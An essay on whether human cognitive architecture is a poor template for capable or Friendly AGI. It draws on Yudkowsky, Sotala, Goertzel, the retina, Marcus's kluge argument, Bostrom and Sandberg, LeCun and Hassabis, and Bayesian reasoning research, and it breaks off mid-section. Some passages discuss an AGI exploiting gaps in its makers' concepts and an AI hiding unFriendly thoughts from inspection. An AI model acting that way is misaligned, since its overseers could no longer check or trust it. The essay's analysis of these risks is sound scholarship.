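# Can neuroscience and cognitive psychology show that the human mind is a poor design for general or safe AI?

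## The two claims and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and perform roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks, or more. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who introduced the term, recalls in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3* that he wanted to distinguish such machines from programs that are very good at narrow tasks. Anyone building an AGI must decide how much to borrow from the human mind. The founders of the field borrowed freely. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for example, called their 1961 report on a problem-solving program "GPS, a program that simulates human thought". Other writers think the human mind is a bad model for AI. Some say it thinks badly because it forgets, tires, misjudges probabilities and believes what flatters it. Some add that nobody could safely trust such a mind with great power, however kind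 it seemed. Neuroscientists and psychologists have documented failings of both sorts, and the question is whether their findings justify either conclusion.

Both conclusions are about cognitive architecture, the fixed machinery of a mind (its memory systems, learning rules and built-in drives) as opposed to what the mind has learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, illustrated the difference with the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories. Genes hold a limited amount of information, but enough to wire the hippocampus, and this wiring is part of the architecture. The hippocampus then records a lifetime of memories, which are learned. A template is a mind whose architecture engineers copy, wholly or in part, to build another mind.

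The capability claim is that human cognitive architecture is a poor template for building AGI, and the safety claim is that it is a poor template for an AI whose Friendliness must be guaranteed. Friendliness is Yudkowsky's term for an AI reliably acting for human benefit, even after it becomes more capable than people.

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a firm wants a machine to keep its books and models it on the mind of its best accountant. She is quick and inventive and catches errors that everyone else misses, but no audit could establish that she would never steal if she had sole charge of the money. Her mind is a good model for a capable machine but not for one whose honesty must be guaranteed, so only the safety claim is true of her. Suppose instead that she is slow and makes arithmetic mistakes that a cheap program would avoid, but her honesty has a simple cause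 that anyone can inspect. Then only the capability claim is true of her. The real claims are about mechanisms that all accountants share, which makes them harder to test, but they are still independent of each other.

Luke Muehlhauser, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made much the same distinction in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge", a clumsy assembly of parts that works well enough. Autopilot software needs a different architecture, because its builders want guarantees about how it will behave. A messy design may be a good way to build a capable system even if it offers no hope of such guarantees. Muehlhauser was not talking about brains, but the point also applies to the human mind, which the psychologist Gary Marcus has called a kluge too.

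### Yudkowsky's warning

Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* for the Singularity Institute, the non-profit that later became MIRI. He defined a Friendly AI by its behavior and said the term did not imply any particular inner workings, "such as duplicating the human friendship instincts". The definition therefore allows for an AI modeled on the human mind. His long discussion of anthropomorphism, the habit of reasoning from human psychology to AI, counts against such a model.

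Yudkowsky's example is a punch on the nose. A person who is punched feels adrenaline rise and their fists close before they think. A young AI would have no such reflex. It might decide to stand somewhere else next time, and it would have to work out a fair amount of game theory before it thought of hitting back. Human retaliation is an intricate adaptation that evolved because hitting back changed how others behaved, and such adaptations do not appear in source code by themselves. Yudkowsky treated selfishness the same way. Natural selection acted mainly on individuals, so evolved goals centre on the individual who has them. A designer would have to add a self-centred goal system to an AI rather than suppress one that was already there.

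In his account, self-serving belief has a similar origin. Four equally able people want to be chief of a tribe. The first admits to wanting the perks. The second means well and promises only to do as well as anyone else. The third wants the perks and lies about her abilities, but her neighbours are good at spotting lies. The fourth sincerely wants to serve and wrongly believes that he would do far better than his rivals, and he gets the votes. Over many generations, contests like this would favour people who seek power while honestly believing that they seek it for the common good. The safety claim starts from this idea, because the sincerity of such people is poor evidence of what they will do in office.

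These thought experiments are backed by evolutionary theory but not by measurements, and they most directly suggest that a machine would lack human vices by default. That supports the safety claim only indirectly. If selfishness and self-deception come from particular evolved machinery, then data on human selfishness are relevant to an AI only when engineers copy that machinery. Yudkowsky also saw a danger in copying only some of it. Other instincts hold human selfishness in check, and he doubted that even the best evolutionary psychologists understood those checks well enough to reproduce them. A machine with the drive but without the checks would be selfish "like a bacterium is selfish". But he did not want to discard the human mind altogether, because he thought a large part of the task was to reproduce the unnoticed complexity that people use when they argue about right and wrong.

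The engineering half of the case came a year later in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, where Yudkowsky (2002) wrote, "Evolution is a useful inspiration but a dangerous template." Natural selection has no foresight and can add a part only if that part gives an immediate advantage. General intelligence arrived late, on top of a large amount of older machinery that has not had time to adapt to it. A human designer can plan several parts together and change them all at once. The human mind is also suited to hunter-gatherer life and to neurons that run at about 200 cycles a second, conditions that a machine need not share.

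Yet the same chapter gives good reasons to be careful with the capability claim, because a part of the mind that looks like a mistake may be needed. Yudkowsky cited evidence from brain damage that the tissue used for face recognition may also serve fine visual expertise in general, so a designer who left it out as a quirk of social primates might lose more than face recognition. Early AI researchers left out the senses because they assumed intelligence didn't need them, and their attempts failed. Yudkowsky allowed that this failure alone proves little, since the programs also lacked other human features, such as legs, but he thought that human thought does rely on the senses. He advised anyone tidying up the human design to worry about leaving out something important.

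### Sotala's list of handicaps

Yudkowsky's later essays appeared on Less Wrong, a forum about human rationality whose founding texts, as *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* points out, drew heavily on psychologists' research into bias. A bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm, such as the rules of probability. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) applied that research to AGI. The paper surveys the ways a mind running on a computer might outdo people: better hardware, the ability to improve itself, easier co-operation, and freedom from what Sotala called human handicaps.

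Some of these handicaps come from limited computing power and faulty rules of thumb. People asked how much a company will have grown in five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has been growing so far. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that people with higher general intelligence show less overconfidence and hindsight bias, which Sotala took as a sign that limited computing power causes at least some errors. He also listed human-centred biases, the tendency to treat every mind as a human one. Justin Barrett and Frank Keil found that people do this with God, even when told not to. The last handicap on his list is socially motivated belief. People may have evolved to hold beliefs that win them allies, whether or not the beliefs are true, and to find respectable reasons for their emotional reactions afterwards.

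The list is uneven as evidence for the capability claim. Sotala granted that some biases may come from methods that make the best possible use of the brain's resources, in which case the problem is the resources and not obviously the design. Misreading alien minds is a handicap only in dealing with alien minds, and a new AGI might be just as bad at reading people. Socially motivated belief looks like the most serious item, since more computing power would not obviously fix a mind that was aiming at something other than the truth. But Sotala presented this as a proposal that others had made, and stated the conclusion only conditionally.

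Sotala's digital minds include whole brain emulations, which he calls uploads. A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that person's thinking. It would have human architecture and still enjoy many of the advantages in the survey, such as running faster and making copies of itself. Those advantages are therefore evidence against running a human mind on neurons, not against its architecture. The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised the paper in 2013 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, left out the biases and based the case for machine superiority on hardware, self-improvement and co-operation. He wrote that somebody still had to show that even these advantages were of the right kind to support the larger conclusions about an intelligence explosion or a catastrophe.

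### Goertzel's counter-proposal

Goertzel was meanwhile leading an AGI project called OpenCog, which the Singularity Institute had helped to fund in 2008. In October 2010 he wrote a blog post, also published by IEET, against what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who pursues advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel accepted that AGI could in the worst case wipe humanity out, but denied that anyone had shown this to be likely. He also doubted that provable safety was feasible, since a theorem applies to the physical world only through assumptions about it. He proposed instead to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment.

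The idea of using the human mind as a template for AI entered the dispute in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel recalled asking Anna Salamon of the Institute, in a class at Rutgers University in 2010, why an AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. She answered that a mind picked at random from the space of possible minds has practically no chance of being Friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody proposes to build a random mind. He and others proposed to give a machine a goal system that looks Friendly and "a cognitive architecture that's roughly human-like", to make it more rational than people in choosing actions that serve its goals, and then to raise it with care and bring it into society. By "human-like" he meant similar in overall organisation. *The Architecture of Human-Like General Intelligence*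 (Goertzel, Iklé and Wigmore, 2012) offered a single diagram of such a mind, made by comparing and merging existing designs.

Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view there and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. Less than three weeks later Sotala posted an attempt, Sotala's draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012), and aimed it squarely at Goertzel's proposal. In short, its premises are these:

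0. At some point people will no longer control the AGI's goals and behaviour.
1. It does not matter whether the AGI understands what its makers wanted, unless that understanding guides its actions in the right way.
2. To bring that about, the makers need some way of defining their intentions.
3. They also need to define the concepts that make up those intentions.
4. The AGI may exploit any difference between its version of a concept and the human one, and the results would probably be catastrophic.
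5. Everyday concepts are complicated and loose, and most have no fully satisfactory definition.
6. An AGI without human inductive biases (the built-in leanings that make people generalise from examples in similar ways) would most likely mislearn the concepts, even if it seemed to have learned them.
7. Its concepts would be opaque, so nobody could properly check them.

Sotala concluded that even an AGI of Goertzel's kind, lovingly brought up, would stand a very large chance of being unFriendly.

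Nothing in this chain implies that the human mind is a bad design. The step about inductive biases even gives some support to the opposite view, because it attributes the danger to the machine's departures from the human pattern. It counts against Goertzel only to the extent that "roughly human-like" is not human-like enough. Someone could accept it and conclude that engineers should copy more of the human mind, as in current proposals to copy human social motives. Only the step about opacity supports the safety claim, since a close copy of a human mind might be just as hard to interpret.

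One reader of the draft asked why a superior intelligence would fail to work out what its makers had meant. Sotala answered that an AGI does not interpret its programming but *is* its programming, just as people who learn why evolution made them hungry still get hungry. The reader replied that Google Maps takes people to the McDonald's they had in mind without understanding any of the concepts involved. Sotala postponed a full answer for lack of time. The objection is stronger now that AI models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, although a machine can use a concept fluently without being guided by it, which was the draft's first point. Another reader thought the real disagreement was over how fragile human values are, and Sotala agreed that this might be so. Goertzel had written in his IEET post that he found them fairly robust, since they had already changed a good deal and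 taken many forms. An imperfect copy of human values might be good enough if he is right, but otherwise a small error in the copy could be as bad as a large one.

### The two arguments in premises

None of these writers set the two claims out as separate arguments. The capability argument needs three premises:

1. Human thinking falls short of a fair standard.
2. The shortfall comes from the architecture.
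3. A feasible alternative does better.

Behavioural experiments can supply half of what premise 1 needs by measuring how far people's judgements lie from some norm. The other half is a defence of the goal, constraints and feasible alternatives against which a design is judged good or poor. Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed about this standard. Muehlhauser measured human thought against logic, probability theory and decision theory. Goertzel objected that the mathematical case for probability theory assumes too much. That case rests on axioms from the physicist Richard Cox, one of which requires, roughly, that every route to a conclusion yield the same estimate of its truth. Only a mind with unlimited computing power could manage that. Muehlhauser replied that finite minds can approximate the ideal. Goertzel answered that no theorem shows explicit use of the probability rules to be the best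 policy when resources are very scarce. Goertzel had the better of this exchange, and more experiments on bias would not have settled it.

Premise 2 needs evidence that separates the effects of the mind's machinery from those of upbringing, schooling and circumstance: training studies, comparisons across cultures, and neuroscience that ties an error to a mechanism. For Premise 3, engineers need to show a working machine, or at least a detailed design, that does better over the same broad range of tasks and under real engineering constraints. Listing more human failings cannot establish Premise 3.

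The safety argument needs four premises:

1. Human benevolence is unreliable.
2. The unreliability would carry over to a machine built alike.
3. Nobody could verify that such a machine was Friendly.
4. People could verify some attainable alternative.

Evidence on premise 1 comes from history and psychology, above all from studies of the same people before and after they gain power, come under pressure or change their surroundings. Premise 2 requires a causal account of which mechanisms produce both kindness and its lapses, and of whether a builder could copy the kindness without the lapses. Evolutionary stories like that of the four would-be chiefs make it plausible that kindness and its lapses are entangled, but they do not identify the mechanisms. Evidence on premise 3 has to come from computer science, and concerns what inspection, testing and proof can establish about a complex learning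 system. In 2001, Yudkowsky advised designers to plan for the worst case, in which nobody can read the AI's thoughts and it could probably hide unFriendly ones if it tried.

Premise 4 is the easiest of the four to forget, and it needs a proof or a working demonstration for some other design. Goertzel suspected that any mind with high general intelligence and realistic computing power must be somewhat unpredictable. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper on what to expect of AGI agents, goes further, arguing that general intelligence requires autonomy, open-ended behaviour and lifelong learning, which inevitably make any such agent capable of harm. If no general intelligence can come with a guarantee, the human template is no worse in this respect than its rivals, and the safety claim fails as a comparison even if everything in it about people is true.

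## What "poorly designed" means

The capability argument assumes that human thinking falls short of a fair standard. Muehlhauser and Goertzel could not agree on one, and without one "poorly designed" means very little. A standard has three parts: the goal the design should serve, the constraints it has to work under, and the alternatives that were actually available. Changing any of these can reverse the verdict on the same design.

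Whether a design is poor depends on the goal, the constraints and the alternatives. A manual typewriter is a terrible design for an office worker who revises long reports, has mains power and could use a laptop, because moving one paragraph means retyping several pages. If the worker mostly wanted to keep a document away from hackers, the typewriter would be better than the laptop. It would also be better for writing reports at a field station with no electricity, where the laptop's battery would run out by the second day. In 1900, when the alternative was a pen, the typewriter was an excellent machine for reports.

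People who call the human mind badly designed often don't state the task or the constraints they are judging it by. The task may be surviving on the savannah or proving theorems, and the constraints may be those of a skull that must fit through a birth canal or those of a data centre. The capability claim is about what an engineer should copy, so the relevant constraints and alternatives are the engineer's. Engineers can do things that evolution can't, so proof that evolution did as well as it could would be weaker support for copying the mind than it seems. Proof that a perfect reasoner would do better is weak support for not copying the mind, since nobody can build a perfect reasoner.

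### The retina

The vertebrate eye is the textbook case of bad design, and it is easier to judge than the mind because people roughly agree on what an eye is for. Its photoreceptors, the cells that detect light, lie at the back of the retina and face away from the light. The nerve cells that process their signals lie in front of them, so light has to pass through these cells first, and some of it scatters on the way. Franze, Grosche and colleagues (2007), in *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina*, quote an older comparison with "placing a thin diffusing screen directly over the film in your camera". The nerve fibres also have to pass back through the retina to leave the eye, which creates a blind spot. A different layout is possible, since squid and octopuses have camera-type eyes whose photoreceptors face the light, as Oomens notes in *A possible origin of the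 inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* (2024).

Franze and colleagues found that Müller cells, support cells that span the whole thickness of the retina (about 0.15 millimetres), guide light through it. The team took freshly dissected guinea pig eyes, removed the photoreceptors, shone light in from the front and photographed an almost regular pattern of bright spots coming through. In reflected light, they saw dark spots instead, which continued through the tissue as tubes. Staining identified the tubes as Müller cells. Rabbit and human retinas and the eyes of living guinea pigs showed the same reflection pattern.

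An optical fibre keeps light in because its core has a higher refractive index than its surroundings. The stalks of the Müller cells had an index of about 1.38, against 1.36 for the neurons around them, and the team calculated that this was enough for cells of that width to guide even red light. They used laser beams to hold single living cells between two optical fibres and measured how much green light crossed from one fibre to the other. When they deliberately misaligned the fibres, up to nine times as much light got across with a cell in place as without one. A cell facing the wrong way carried significantly less.

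This weakens the charge considerably. Earlier measurements had already shown that the retina scatters back only 1 to 5 per cent of incoming light, although Franze and colleagues thought the total scattering was probably at least twice that. In the fovea, the small area used for sharp vision, the nerve layers do not cover the photoreceptors at all. But the retina could still be a poor design with a good repair. National Geographic's *Living optic fibres bypass the retina's incompetent design* reported the discovery as an ingenious solution to a "ludicrous" arrangement, and the facts allow that reading, because light reaches a squid's photoreceptors directly and needs no guide.

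A full answer to the charge has to name an advantage of the inverted layout, and *Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina* (2009) describes one. A camera-type eye needs a gap between the lens and the photoreceptors so that the image can come into focus. An inverted retina keeps its nerve cells in that gap, whereas a retina that faces the light has to keep them behind the photoreceptors, which makes the eye bigger. The saving matters most in small eyes, and the paper concludes that it most likely helped vertebrates to evolve image-forming eyes. In 2022 the neurobiologists Baden and Nilsson argued that the inverted design has many notable benefits, and that evolution might never have exploited them if the retina had started off the other way round.

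Some biologists still think the layout is a handicap. Many vertebrates have a tapetum, a layer behind the retina that reflects light back through it and makes a cat's eyes shine at night. The Human Evolution Blog's *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023) describes an analysis of the vertebrate family tree in which the tapetum appears to have evolved separately dozens of times, and cites this as evidence that it compensates for the backwards retina. That inference is shaky, because a second pass of light would help an animal that hunts in the dark whichever way its photoreceptors faced.

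Whether the inverted retina is a good design therefore depends on the eye. It probably is for a small fish. In an eye as large as a human's, the space it saves matters less, and it is unclear whether the design is good. A camera maker with plenty of room has no obvious reason to copy it. Oomens explores the possibility that inversion was an unavoidable result of the way eyes evolved. If so, the squid's layout was never available to vertebrates, though a camera maker could still use it.

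The example of the retina should make people slower to call some part of the mind a mistake. Anatomists knew about Müller cells, and physiologists had found many other functions for them, long before anyone showed that they guide light. The optics of an eye are also simple compared with memory or motivation. A psychologist who shows that people forget things is in much the same position as the anatomist who first saw that the retina was backwards. Both have found something odd and may have measured its drawbacks, but neither yet knows what it does or what would be lost without it. It would be just as hasty, though, to find one use for a part and conclude that nothing could do the job better.

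### Marcus's kluge

Gary Marcus made a well-known case against the mind's design in his 2008 book *Kluge*. At its strongest, the case rests less on human error than on evolutionary history. Evolution can only modify what already exists, one immediately useful step at a time, as Yudkowsky had also argued. The biologist François Jacob, whom an IEET article quotes, called evolution a "tinkerer, not an engineer". The usual analogy is a climber who can only walk uphill, and who therefore reaches a peak but cannot cross the valley to a higher one.

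The eye may again be an example. If a recent proposal about its origin is right, it developed in a way no engineer would have chosen. According to Zimmer (2026), writing in *The New York Times*, Baden, Nilsson and their colleagues propose that the two eyes of vertebrates evolved from a single patch of light-sensitive cells on top of the head of an animal that lived mostly buried in the sea floor about 560 million years ago. In their account, two parts of this patch moved to the sides of the head and became retinas. What remained is the pineal gland, which in mammals has sunk deep into the brain, where it can no longer detect light and has to get its information about day and night from the eyes. One computational biologist who was not involved called the idea compelling but said it was not yet settled.

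Marcus saw the same kind of history in human memory. A computer gives each item an address and goes there to fetch it, which Marcus called "postal-code memory". Human memory works by context: a place, a smell or a mood brings back whatever went with it before. That suits an animal that needs the right response in the right surroundings, but it is much less useful to a commuter looking for a parked car, because the car park brings back yesterday's space and last week's along with today's. Marcus thought that exact addresses "would have been terrifically useful for us", but that evolution never found them. This argument can succeed even if most human errors have some other cause, as long as some central piece of the mind's architecture owes its form to history and an engineer starting afresh could improve on it.

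The review *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* accepts the general point about evolution but criticises almost everything Marcus built on it. An apparent flaw may be a kluge, but it may also be an adaptation whose purpose is easy to miss, a drawback of something else that works well, or a habit that was once useful and no longer is. For example, Marcus treats men's tendency to overestimate how interested women are in them as a kluge, but selection would have favoured this error if missed chances reduced a man's number of descendants more than rebuffs did. The reviewer complains that Marcus rarely tries to rule such explanations out. Most chapters end with a newer, deliberate system added to an older, reflexive one, and say little about how evolution got from one to the other. Many of the psychology experiments in the book have also failed to replicate, including the famous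 one in which people walked more slowly after reading words about old age.

The reviewer's more serious complaint is that Marcus judges human memory against a perfect store without asking what resources the store would need, how long a search through it would take, or whether a mind that kept everything would learn as well. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network on grammar. With an extensive memory, it failed to pick up the core concepts. When Elman made the network forget everything after a few words, it learned the basic rules. It learned more as he gradually lengthened its memory, and it ended up ahead of the network that had started with the full amount. The reviewer asks whether limited memory might be a necessary part of learning rather than a defect. This is a fair question that Marcus should have asked, although one small network is weak evidence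 that the answer is yes, and modern language models learn grammar very well with long stretches of text in view.

Marcus was not quite asking for perfection, since every computer already has postal-code memory. But nobody has shown that a whole mind built around such memory would learn and generalise as well as a person does. Large language models spread what they learn in training over billions of numerical connection strengths instead of keeping each fact at its own address, and they make memory errors too. However, an engineer can connect such a model to a database and let it look up what it needs, much as people use notebooks. The realistic alternative to human memory may therefore be something similar to human memory with an external store added. This is still a criticism of the human mind as a template for AI, but a milder one than Marcus made.

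### Why evolution has not already done it

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) offers a way to tell real opportunities for improvement from apparent ones. It is about human enhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes and other interventions that would make healthy people function better. Bostrom and Sandberg argue that anyone who proposes an enhancement should first explain why people have not already evolved to be that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Evolution has had a very long time to produce improvements, so if nobody can explain why an apparent one has not evolved, it probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg think there are three main kinds of good explanation: changed tradeoffs, value discordance and evolutionary restrictions.

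Distractibility is an example of a changed tradeoff. Hunter-gatherers needed to notice what was happening at the edge of their vision to spot predators and enemies, and they had little use for an ability to shut everything out. Office work and mathematics favour concentration over that awareness. A drug that let people concentrate for hours without noticing anything else would have been dangerous then and might be useful now, which is enough to explain why people did not already evolve that ability. Scarce food forced other tradeoffs of this kind, since the brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy.

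Value discordance is a gap between what selection rewards and what people want. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of a drug that would make people more compassionate. The body could presumably have made a similar substance, so greater compassion must have had some disadvantage. The disadvantage was probably that very compassionate people cannot credibly threaten savage retaliation, they spare enemies who come back another day, and they help others more than they will ever be repaid for. This would have hurt their own reproduction. But a society might want more of exactly these effects. Bostrom and Sandberg think that even a band of hunter-gatherers could have been better off with such a person in it, although evolution was not selecting for what was best for the band.

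Their evolutionary restrictions are cases where a change would have increased fitness but evolution could not make it. The appendix easily becomes infected, and before surgery the infection was often fatal, so people would probably have been better off without one. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so each small step towards losing the organ would have made things worse. Natural selection cannot remove it in one go, the way a surgeon can, so evolution is stuck like Marcus's climber on the lower mountain.

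Materials and time also limited what evolution could produce. Living cells build with proteins in water, so they could hardly have grown high-performance silicon chips, even if such chips might have been useful. Selection is also slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. Writing is only about 5,500 years old, so selection has had little time to adapt the brain to it.

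These explanations lead to different conclusions for someone building an AGI. If human distractibility reflects an old tradeoff, the engineer has to ask which side of the tradeoff the machine is on. A theorem prover can ignore its surroundings, but an AI agent that reads web pages, some of which hackers have booby-trapped, might need some of the hunter-gatherer's wariness. If human compassion is limited because more of it brought no evolutionary advantage, an engineer who copies human social motives has no reason to stop at the human level. This fits Yudkowsky's view that evolved goals centre on the individual who has them, and it makes the human mind a flawed template for a benevolent machine, though perhaps one that engineers could correct. Only the restrictions support Marcus's view that the mind is poorly designed even for the purposes it evolved to serve.

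Bostrom and Sandberg urge caution about restrictions in particular. Showing that evolution could not have used one particular means is not enough, because the challenge still stands if evolution could have reached the same effect another way. In the case of postal-code memory, brains could not have grown memory chips, but cells already keep long and very accurate records in DNA, so it is not obvious that accurate storage was out of reach. Perhaps evolution could not produce exact recall, or perhaps exact recall would have taken too many resources or interfered with something else. Marcus's argument works only in the first case.

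The challenge is also a stronger objection to discarding the human design than to adjusting it. Bostrom and Sandberg are optimistic about adjustments because modifying a design takes much less skill than creating it, just as fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads is far easier than designing a car. An engineer who builds an AGI from scratch gives up this advantage. Bostrom and Sandberg would also expect a nasty surprise if the engineer left out a part of the mind because it looked useless, without knowing why evolution kept it. Yudkowsky had given much the same warning in 2002.

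### Which tasks count

Engineers can settle many questions about constraints and alternatives by building things, but they can't settle what the goal should be that way. In December 2025, two of the most prominent people in AI publicly disagreed about it. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported the exchange. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they have too little memory to search the huge tree of possible moves.

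Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2007, is the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis made the weaker claim that brains are "extremely general". He argued that the human brain, like the large AI models, is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He also pointed out that although Magnus Carlsen may not play perfect chess, people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

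In February 2026, LeCun's side set out its position at more length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026). The paper argues that people call themselves general only because they define generality by what people can do. Carlsen, for example, is good at chess compared with other people, but not compared with a program that is not very hard to write. The paper also argues that people adapt superbly to the range of tasks evolution prepared them for and poorly to tasks outside it, which they do not notice because they cannot see their own blind spots. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a small fraction of all possible problems.

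Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, their term for a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

The two sides disagree mainly about which set of tasks to judge a mind by. They disagree about the facts less than their tone suggests. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of remarkable things.

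The Turing machine argument doesn't help much with that. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable, but that doesn't make it a good template for AGI. Hassabis's point about science and the 747 is much better because it is about what brains have achieved under real constraints. It is also a problem for Goldfeder and colleagues' argument. Either the range of tasks that evolution prepared people for is enormous, since it includes designing a jumbo jet, or people adapt to new tasks better than the paper suggests.

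Chess shows that machines can exceed human performance, but it is weaker evidence for the capability claim. An AGI, by definition, has to cover roughly the range of things that people do, and a chess engine beats Carlsen at only one of them. A single expert machine is therefore not an alternative to a mind, though a large enough collection of them might be, and Goldfeder and colleagues suggest building strong specialists and combining them. Although they reject the human mind as a measure of success, they borrow from its architecture to explain how such a system might work. They cite the brain, which they describe as "a system of systems", and the internal models of the world that people and animals are thought to use for planning.

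Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to mathematics, in the form of the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is about search. Let f be a function that gives a score to every item in some finite set, and let d be the list of scores that a search method has found after trying m different items. For any two methods a and b,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

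where each sum runs over every possible function f. In other words, if all possible problems count equally, every method of search does equally well on average, and that includes picking items blindly.

A similar result holds for learning. Suppose that each of three days is either wet or dry, which makes eight possible sequences. One forecaster always predicts that the third day will be like the second, and another always predicts the opposite. Each is right for four of the eight sequences. In most real climates the first forecaster does better, but only because its rule assumes that weather tends to last, which happens to be true there.

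The theorem therefore implies that every successful learner, including the human mind and any future AGI, relies on assumptions that suit its world. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no system could meet a definition of AGI that requires excellence at everything computable.

The theorem doesn't show that all minds are equally good at the tasks of this world, or that the human mind is bad at them, because it gives every possible problem the same weight, and nearly all possible problems are noise. A rule that takes a hundred yes-or-no inputs has about 10^30 possible cases, and most such rules have no description much shorter than a list of the answer in every case. No computer on Earth could store that list. People can handle only a tiny fraction of these problems, but so can every machine that anybody will ever build, and no one would want the rest solved. The problems people care about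 come from a world with stable objects, causes and physical laws. On those problems, one mind can be better than another at every task without contradicting the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't show how far a machine should specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves none for any of them, which assumes that each task needs its own share. But tasks often have a common structure, so practice at one helps with another, as they acknowledge. They also point out that learning several tasks together can harm performance when the tasks require conflicting changes to a model. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger. There is good evidence for both specialisation (AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins) and breadth (language models that translate, summarise and write code with a single set of connection strengths).

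An engineer who discards the human mind's assumptions thus has to replace them with others. We have no reason to expect the human assumptions to be best for predicting how proteins fold, since humans did not evolve to do that. But human inductive biases are an advantage in learning what people mean by "harm" or "fair", as Sotala implied in a 2012 draft, so the specialisation that LeCun criticises in the human mind is useful for that task.

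## What errors of reasoning show

Most of the evidence that people think badly comes from one kind of experiment. A psychologist sets a task, works out the right answer from a norm such as logic or probability theory, and measures how far people's answers are from it. The psychologist looks for errors that lean the same way in one person after another, since these are more likely than random slips to have a common cause. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built the "heuristics and biases" research programme on this method in the 1970s. They attributed the errors to heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually work but fail in predictable ways.

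The norm need not supply a single right answer. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the first. But if they are told that 400 people will die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, they tend to choose the second. There may be no correct attitude to risk, but an attitude that depends on the wording is hard to defend.

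Psychologists who accept such results still disagree about what causes them. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1972 that man "is not Bayesian at all", meaning that people do not revise their beliefs as probability theory requires. But people's answers may depart from a norm because of how the mind works, how the experimenter posed the question, or a sensible decision not to spend long on it. The departure alone therefore cannot establish Kahneman and Tversky's claim.

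### A positive mammogram

The best-known example is about breast cancer. Suppose that 1 per cent of forty-year-old women who attend routine screening have the disease. A mammogram detects 80 per cent of these cancers, but it is also positive for 9.6 per cent of women without cancer. The problem is to estimate how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer. David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 out of 100 physicians answered a similar problem with a figure between 70 and 80 per cent.

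Bayes' theorem gives the right answer. If H stands for having cancer and D for a positive test, then

P(H | D) = P(H) P(D | H) / [P(H) P(D | H) + P(not H) P(D | not H)]

= (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078.

The woman's chance of having cancer is about 7.8 per cent, roughly a tenth of what the physicians thought. Cancer is so rare in this group that false alarms far outnumber real cases.

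Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) present the same facts as counts in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer, again 7.8 per cent. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies because a doctor would collect them by keeping track of patients as they came in.

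The two psychologists gave 15 problems of this type to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student saw every problem in two versions, a week apart, and wrote down their reasoning. An answer counted as Bayesian only if the number was right, give or take rounding, and the student had reached it by a valid method. Students gave Bayesian answers to 16 per cent of the problems with percentages and 46 per cent of those with natural frequencies. A shorter wording, which gave the overall number of positive results directly, raised these figures to 28 and 50 per cent. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that physicians benefited too, with 8 per cent solving the mammography problem when it used percentages and 46 per cent when it used frequencies.

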